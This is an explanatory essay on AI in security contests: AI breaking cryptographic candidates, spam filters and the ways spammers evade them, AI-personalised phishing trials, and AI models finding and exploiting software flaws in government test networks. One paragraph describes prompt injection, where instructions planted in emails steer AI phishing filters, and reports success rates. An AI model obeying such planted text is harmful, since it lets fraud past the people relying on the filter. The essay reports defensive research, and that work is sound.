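In *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) points out that the HAWK-256 figures come from Anthropic's summary. The technical paper gives a drop from 2⁶² to 2³⁸ on one measure of attack complexity and from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵² on another. He also considers the AES speed-up less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key. That would take about 1.3 trillion years at a trillion messages a second, and the new method does not reduce the number of messages. When the attack is adjusted to balance data and time,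 the total improvement is 2.7 bits, or a factor of about 6.5.

Neither attack threatened any system in use. HAWK was only a proposal, and its weakness does not affect the lattice standards NIST has adopted. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) thought, in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, that the failure to find a stronger attack on AES might be the more important result. Less-studied ciphers are more at risk. Anthropic also reported breaking 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps.

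Outsiders could check the HAWK attack easily because it produced working keys. Anthropic had sent it to HAWK's designers in June, and the cryptographer Daniel Apon independently confirmed the attack on the day of publication. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. They could have doubled the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed. The AES attack is too large for anyone to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking by hand what the model had found in a week.

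HAWK's designers were less surprised by Anthropic's discovery than the headlines suggested. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. An anonymous paper dated 17 July, which its author later attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had already given a different, weaker attack. If Anthropic had kept its discovery secret, others would probably have made it within a month or two.

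AI had also helped defend HAWK that summer. In June four researchers proposed an attack that, if their assumptions were right, would have broken the scheme at any practical key length. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days with AI models turning the attack into a program. One step had to succeed reasonably often for the attack to work, but it succeeded in only 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. One assumption was wrong, and Saarinen published the refutation ten days after the attack appeared.

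### Whether the timing suits defenders

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a response to the July results, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green expected symmetric ciphers to hold up well. He was less sure about public-key methods, because too few people had studied the underlying problems to rule out better attacks. But he thought the timing "could not be better", because the world was already replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms, and AI could expose the weak candidates before anyone depended on them. HAWK fits this argument. Green allowed for one exception, that AI might undermine all the hard problems at once.

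By October he had become more pessimistic. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, disagreed with him, citing cryptographers' habit of over-engineering their ciphers. Over-engineering protects well against an attack that is a thousand times faster, which removes about ten bits of security, but poorly against a shortcut like the one that broke SIKE.

Since then AI has found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some current systems. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models at both companies had found the weaknesses, which lie in the mathematics rather than in software. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and withheld their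 methods.

The announcements did not name the broken algorithm. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", based on the agency's list of algorithms to look for. Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was not convinced, because the agency had preferred larger curves and long RSA keys well before the discovery. Later reporting supports Valsorda's inference. Victor Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, cites a New York Times report that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. The agency still lists RSA as an acceptable stopgap, which Bellovin reads as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

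The replacements look sound so far. One of four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November describes a quantum attack on the new lattice standards, but a review panel estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Alexander Martin (2026) reports that the panel found no new way for an ordinary computer to break them. He also says that one of those standards, ML-KEM, already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web.

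Green was therefore right that defenders were lucky with the timing. If the discovery had come in 2020, they would have had no finished standard to move to. But he was thinking mainly of flaws in candidates, and this flaw is in a method that has secured messages for about twenty years. Any recorded traffic that relied on that method alone is exposed, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Signatures are further behind than encryption, because a system stays open to forgery until it rejects every vulnerable key.

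Until the migration is finished, its safety depends on secrecy, as Bletchley's success did, though here the secret protects the people changing their ciphers. The secret may not last, since the Times reports that Anthropic knew of the weakness by October at the latest and that OpenAI replicated it in November. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) relays reports that the leading American laboratories have stopped such work at the government's request, partly for fear that China would steal it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A foreign agency that made them would have good reason to keep them secret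 and use them to read others' messages. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own vulnerable systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

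## Spam and spam filters

A spammer can find out in minutes whether his messages are getting through, by opening an account with a mail provider and writing to himself, whereas a navy could use a broken cipher for years without finding out. Rewording a message takes the spammer almost no effort, and adjusting a filter takes the provider little more. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, has therefore gone through far more rounds of measure and countermeasure than any of the military contests. Filters now keep most of it out of people's inboxes, but spammers still send it.

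### How a filter scores words

Early filters relied on hand-written rules. By 1998, researchers had tried using real mail to calculate the probability that a message was spam, and the programmer Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) made the idea popular. Graham argued that a probability has a definite meaning, whereas nobody knows how many points a rule should give a message for containing the word "sex".

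The filter counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. It then scores a new message by multiplying ratios:

odds of spam = (spam ÷ legitimate mail) × (frequency of word 1 in spam ÷ its frequency in legitimate mail) × (the same for word 2) × …

This method is called naive Bayes. It is naive because it treats each word as independent evidence, although words like "pills" and "pharmacy" tend to appear together. The table gives invented figures for six words.

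| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| discount | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| click | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 1/10 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | 1/5 |
| thanks | 5% | 25% | 1/5 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam exceed 100 to 1. An advertisement containing the first three words has odds of 20 × 50 × 5, or 5,000 to 1, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words below the unchanged advertisement, the odds fall to 20 to 1 and the message gets through. Lowering the limit to 10 to 1 would catch it but would also block more legitimate mail, and most people would rather delete a few advertisements than lose a message from their doctor.

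The added words have to be well chosen. Graham, in *Plan for Spam FAQ*, pointed out that his filter used only the fifteen most telling words in a message, so padding with neutral words like "onion" would achieve nothing. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary writing and rare in spam worked much better, and with the best choice of source text, fewer than 150 were enough for either filter. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only about 30.

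Lowd and Meek set the filters to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, which few users would accept. When they lowered this to 5 per cent, the attacks became easier. Their early results suggested that frequent retraining was an effective defence, because a word typical of legitimate mail stops helping spam get through once enough spam contains it.

### Predicting the disguise

Retraining responds to a trick after spammers have used it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to anticipate such tricks. They first worked out which changes would get each spam message past an ordinary filter with the least effort. They then built a second filter that considers, for each incoming message, which spam messages those changes would have turned into it. The more probable those originals are, the more likely the filter is to classify the message as spam.

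Both filters were tested on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The second filter missed only 93 of these altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the second filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

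These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the spammer does not know about the new filter. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting to each other. The second filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. When the spammer used a set of innocent words, the retrained filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, so they gradually looked innocent again and became worth using. Some versions of this game have a stable solution, like the mixture of guarded and unguarded roads in the earlier example, but calculating it requires knowing the probability of every possible message.

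### Which tricks lasted

Real spammers also abandoned many of their tricks. In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked these tricks with SpamAssassin, a free filter that tests for many different signs of spam. They ran 495 tests on an archive averaging about 39,000 spam messages a month. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* reports that 48 per cent of the features Pu and Webb tested for had disappeared or nearly disappeared by the end, 13 per cent persisted, and 39 per cent fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern.

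Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages, most of them from 2003 to 2007, and got 51, 31 and 18 per cent. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions. Irwin and Friedman also counted features that never appeared in their sample as extinct, so the share that died out was probably lower than 51 per cent.

Some features of spam survived even though spammers could read the test that detected them. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005) uses one published rule to show that a very successful rule can stay effective long after publication. The rule recognised a particular format for the line dividing one part of an email from the next. It matched 17 per cent of a large spam collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. One likely reason is that the format came from the spammers'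 software, and a spammer who had bought the software could change his wording much more easily than its code. Also, a trick that fails against one provider's filter may still work against another's.

### What 350 million messages earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what spam achieved after filtering. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a *botnet*, or network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Storm was already sending advertisements for an online pharmacy. The researchers changed the links in some of these messages to point to a copy of the pharmacy's website, which recorded visits but took no payment details. The experiment ran for 26 days.

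| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Mail servers rejected three-quarters of the messages, partly because of bad addresses and partly because of blacklists. Filters then stopped most of the rest. In the researchers' test accounts, about 1 message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about 1 in 760. These figures cover one campaign over a few weeks, so they are not a reliable ranking of the services.

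The 28 orders would have brought in just over $2,700, according to CircleID. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that hiring someone to send spam cost up to $80 per million messages. At that price the campaign would have cost about $27,800, ten times its sales. It could have made money only for someone who sent spam far more cheaply, such as the botnet's owners. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to spread malicious software. About one person ran the program for every 265,000 postcards, compared with one buyer for every 12 million pharmacy advertisements.

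Kanich and colleagues argue that filters had changed how spammers worked without greatly reducing the problem. Spammers had responded to blacklists by using other people's computers, and to filters that examined wording by making every message slightly different and sending even more. By then they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day worldwide.

### The McColo shutdown

In November 2008 internet companies cut off McColo, a hosting firm whose customers ran the control computers for several botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75 per cent of the world's spam to those botnets. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists of computers that send spam, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus thought the low ones probably came from firms that counted only the spam that blacklists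 had not blocked. McColo later regained a connection for a few hours, and the botnets immediately began sending spam again.

*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87 per cent of the regions that sent spam temporarily sent less. Spam started to rise again two weeks after the shutdown. By Google's count, it returned to its old level in the second half of March 2009, after about four months, while eWeek reports that Symantec's MessageLabs dated the recovery to February. Google's data also suggested that spammers were adopting new strategies to protect themselves against similar shutdowns.

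Ordinary users gained less from the McColo shutdown than the spam totals suggest. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) describes a study by Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge, who examined mail arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider. Blacklists had already been stopping most of the spam that disappeared. Clayton's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, adds that the provider had thrown away 900,000 messages to nonexistent accounts on some days before the shutdown, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. The shutdown therefore saved the provider a lot of work but did much less to reduce the spam in its customers' inboxes.

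### Why filters came out ahead

A large mail provider sees messages to hundreds of millions of accounts, so it can notice that thousands of strangers have received the same link within a few minutes. Its users also report the spam that gets through, which gives it fresh examples for retraining. Engineers can then protect every account by installing the better filter on the provider's own servers, which almost eliminates the production and deployment stages of the response. By contrast, the German navy had to make a new radar receiver for each U-boat, and the Allies had to ship new codebooks around the world.

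Providers judge the sender as well as the text. Ramachandran and Feamster analyzed the network origins of more than 10 million spam messages in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*. A spammer can reword a message at no cost, but he needs another computer once a blacklist includes his. Kanich and colleagues followed a blacklist that held between 4 and 6 million addresses at a time, all of which had sent mail to decoy accounts.

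Authentication makes it harder for spammers to exploit somebody else's reputation. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and a key for checking its digital signatures. The receiving provider can reject a message that claims to come from the bank but fails these checks, whatever its wording. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail in 2024. But authentication only establishes which domain sent a message. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the bank's and pass every check, although a new domain has no good reputation.

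None of this ended spam, because sending it is so cheap that even a tiny response rate can be profitable. *Is Email Business Dying?*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, called spam a persistent problem and its senders increasingly sophisticated, although some reports took falling volumes as a sign that the business was dying. Many fraudsters now send fewer messages and choose their victims more carefully. In *phishing*, a fraudster tries to trick people into giving up a password or opening something harmful, and in *spear phishing*, the fraudster tailors the message to one person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 per cent of data breaches.

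Other fraudsters use text messages, which email filters don't scan. *ALHD* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written Arabic, cites figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, showing that phishing by text message rose by 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. The group counted 932,923 phishing attacks of all kinds in that quarter. Better email filters may have pushed fraudsters towards text messages, but the growth could also be due to people banking and shopping more on their phones.

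### How much spam AI writes, and whether it gets through

By April 2025 AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports these estimates from its joint study with Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. To see how often the detectors were wrong, they also ran them on emails from before the release of ChatGPT, almost none of which AI could have written.

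The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes. Senders also seemed to be using AI to write several versions of a message so they could see which worked best, much as the Storm botnet's templates varied each message in 2008. Asaf Cidon and Wei Hao's team concluded that attackers were mainly improving their prose, and Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were not changing their strategies.

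The study's sample contains only emails that Barracuda had caught, so it cannot show whether AI-written spam gets through more often. In a laboratory test, rewriting spam with a language model got up to 73.7 per cent of it past SpamAssassin, at a cost of 0.17 cents a message. Using a dictionary to replace words got at most 0.4 per cent through. Filtering by wording therefore gives less protection than it used to, but a large provider would also check the sender's history and the number of similar messages arriving.

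Those checks are weaker against a small campaign from new domains. When Czybik and colleagues tested a German university's commercial filter on their phishing emails, it flagged 1 of 3,949. The emails looked like ordinary academic correspondence. Czybik and colleagues say that human-written phishing emails are just as hard to distinguish from legitimate mail, so the result is better evidence about targeted mail than about AI.

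### Whether AI-written phishing fools more people

The same researchers ran the largest test of personalised AI phishing so far, on about 7,700 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig. For each person with information online, a set of small AI models read the first five search results for their email address, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed an email. A researcher with phishing experience wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other staff received one of two generic emails. The university exempted all the emails from its filter so that the trial would measure only how people responded.

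| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give the third rate as 10.0 per cent because they divide by emails sent instead of emails delivered. Among smaller groups of recipients who had information online, about 7 per cent clicked on the generic AI email and 5 per cent on the generic human one. Compared with those groups, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The paper's conclusion that personalisation almost tripled the rate overstates the effect, because most people who got the generic emails had no information online, and such people clicked less.

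The emails were least effective on staff with the longest profiles, who clicked 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with more than 12 per cent for the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vague messages, but they repeated the few facts in short ones.

Stronger models have matched human experts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people designed using rules about persuasion. But in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated emails and expert-written ones both had a click rate of 54 per cent. Having a person improve the AI's emails raised the rate only to 56 per cent. The Braunschweig rates are lower partly because the university had warned its staff to expect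 a phishing exercise and had already trained them.

The costs suggest that even with the weaker models, careful targeting, which used to take hours of skilled work, may now be cheaper per victim than mass mailing. The personalised emails cost about 3 cents each, some 375 times the 2008 bulk price of $80 per million. But at that bulk price, each visit to the fake pharmacy would have cost about $2.60, while each click in Braunschweig cost about 30 cents. The 30 cents excludes the cost of domains and sending, and a click on a conference invitation may be worth less than a visit to a shop.

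### What AI adds to filtering

Defenders can use the same models to judge incoming mail by its intent rather than its vocabulary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected phishing with 97.25 per cent accuracy across 381 emails and raised no false alarms. The test was too small to show that an email provider could rely on the model. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 in 130 legitimate emails would have had about a one in twenty chance of blocking none of them.

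*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models in four languages and found that false alarms were a serious problem. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of legitimate emails, GPT-4o 10 per cent and Grok-3 24 per cent. Even at the lowest rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose more than one of them. In Bangla, Claude's rate rose to 31 per cent. The detection rates are less informative, because the published percentages fit a sample of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. Newer models probably catch more phishing and raise fewer false alarms.

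AI filters also have a new weakness, because attackers can put instructions to the model in an email. This technique, called prompt injection, serves much the same purpose as adding innocent words did against older filters. Prompt injection, repeated rewording and switching languages succeeded between 10 and 40 per cent of the time in the same tests. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) proposes training detectors on AI-written phishing, so that defenders can prepare for new wording before criminals send it.

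Czybik and colleagues doubt that any filter will reliably catch personalised phishing, and recommend limiting the harm a click can do. An attacker can't log in with a stolen password alone if the university requires a second proof of identity. If each account can reach only the systems its owner needs, an attacker who gets in has less to steal.

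## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Most software, unlike a large provider's email filter, runs on computers its maker does not control, so when the maker repairs a flaw, each customer has to install the repair. Until they do, attackers can keep using the flaw. AI now helps people find flaws, exploit them and write repairs, but it has done much less to speed up installation.

### The life of a flaw

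A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an intruder do something the owner would not allow, such as read other people's files. Flaws sometimes go undiscovered for years. An attacker who finds one writes an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to get in. A well-meaning finder instead reports the flaw to the software's maker, normally in private, and the maker writes a *patch*, which corrects the faulty code. Everybody who runs the program then has to install the patch. Security researchers call a flaw that the maker does not yet know about a *zero-day*, because the maker has had no days to repair it.

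The exploit is a measure and the patch is its countermeasure. A sound patch makes the exploit useless on any computer where the patch is installed, whereas wartime radar kept part of its effect even against U-boats with good receivers. But attackers can also compare the old code with the new and learn of a flaw they had not known about. Publishing a patch therefore protects customers who install it promptly but increases the risk to those who delay.

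In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years for its own use. The agency's exploit leaked the next month. In May, two months after the patch came out, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

### How long flaws stayed secret and systems stayed open

The best older evidence on secret flaws comes from Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. In a typical year, outsiders independently found about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile. At that rate, somebody else would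 find one of an attacker's ten secret flaws about every two years.

AI could shorten the time that a secret software flaw stays useful to whoever holds it. Two groups that run similar models over the same code may well find the same flaws, just as several people found weaknesses in the HAWK signature scheme within weeks of one another. Each repair would then be more likely to remove a flaw that someone else was secretly keeping for an attack.

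Once a flaw is public, attackers have usually moved faster than the owners of affected systems. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Some of those attacks came before the patch, which lowers the average. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. After a year, 8 per cent were still unfixed.

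Both sets of figures predate the AI models of 2026. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### From a repair contest to Project Glasswing

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was the first large public trial of AI on the defenders' side. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs and wrote patches for 11 of them.

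On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could search their own software for flaws, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". The aim was to give defenders a lead by letting them repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

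How much Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working exploit. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead.

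The best models scored close to the maximum on every good test Epoch AI had for finding flaws, so it instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded. The total was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for enough runs. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

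The result for curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. One program is a small sample, but the result suggests that repeated searching can leave few flaws for the next model to find.

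Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in discovery came mostly from sorting real flaws from false ones. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, so maintainers don't have to investigate every report by hand. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits therefore made it more useful for repair as well as dangerous.

### The test networks of April and December

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, uses simulated company networks to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Attacking one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, and its designers deliberately left a way in. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

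The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through it in every completed run.

| Model | Network | Successful runs | Typical run |
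|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The times and costs are medians reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this one network, because a true success rate below 78 per cent would produce that result less than one time in twenty.

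Besides applying known methods, both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can write working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given a general instruction.

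Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that helped the attackers. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Zero Energy had automatic controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one from outside.

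The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services. This could have made the task harder or easier, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, with no one responding to the attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

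### Arguments for each side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that defenders have a natural advantage in computer security and nine that attackers do. He then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken those arguments.

Several of the arguments that favor defenders rest on their owning the network. They can record almost everything on it and run large models on powerful computers nearby. An intruder who wants to search a gigabyte of the victim's software for flaws must either use the victim's machines or send the data out, and either could expose him. But this doesn't protect open-source programs, which an attacker can download and search on his own computers.

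Defenders also outnumber attackers and can share what they learn, while an attacker who shares an exploit risks revealing it to defenders. Defenders can set up several barriers, so that one mistake exposes the intruder, and can slow down suspicious actions such as large file transfers.

However, an attacker needs only one success and can choose the target and the moment. Defenders must keep their systems working and usually face more bureaucracy. Lohn also notes that when AI makes attacks cheap enough to repeat, defenders must lower each attack's chance of success just to keep the number of break-ins the same.

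Faster AI could help either attackers or defenders. Suppose a security team has a one-in-ten chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. About 1 per cent of attacks lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would escape detection. The figure would be 20 per cent for attacks lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, and 57 per cent for attacks as short as its fastest run. To reduce the figure for 15.4-hour attacks to 1 per cent, the team would need about a one-in-four chance of detection each hour. AI might make that possible, but the December test had no defending team and so did not measure this.

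Lohn concludes that AI will not favour either attackers or defenders in every respect. According to CSET's summary of his work, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that overwhelm defenders and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders who are slow to patch flaws do not meet the second condition.

### Whether attackers gain first

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article for the website Lawfare, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection. AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but he thinks it is poor at producing anything original or deceptive. He calls this difference an "automation gap" and expects it to be widest where the stakes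 are highest, because large organisations have the most data to analyse and their attackers need the most cunning.

His evidence is a set of attacks that were less impressive than the headlines suggested. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an attack on about 30 targets, but got into only a few. In another case, hackers used more than 1,000 prompts to guide AI models in stealing 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, a group had stolen more than 15 times as much data without AI.

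Maschmeyer's article appeared the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so those cases involved weaker models. The December test contradicts his claim that AI models struggle to be original, at least on an unmonitored network. It did not test his claim about deception, because the models had no security team to deceive.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the next few years. Its experts expect attackers to benefit first because AI can compress their work into fewer steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. In the longer term, the experts think AI could let defenders search, repair and monitor their systems continuously, which would favour defenders because they can see more of their own systems than attackers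 can.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes another reason for attackers to gain first, given by David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC. An attacking program gets a clear signal when its exploit works, and it can keep trying until one does. A defending program may get no signal that it has prevented an attack, and its mistakes affect a live business. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the defence to human speed.

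Events in 2026 partly support this forecast, though the first large change was on the defenders' side. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The same was still true in early November, when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

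Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, together with software written for security testing. They exploited no new weaknesses. So discovery helped defenders first, as Maschmeyer's theory would suggest, and attackers then gained from flaws that organisations had not fixed. The rise also shows that attackers can benefit from AI without a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

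### What a defenders' head start buys

A restricted release gives defenders a head start until attackers can get an equally good model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish a multi-stage attack simulation. Epoch AI says some claims that the two models were equal came from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, and it found the version released in April clearly better at exploits. OpenAI could also put safeguards on GPT-5.5 and withdraw access from people who misused it.

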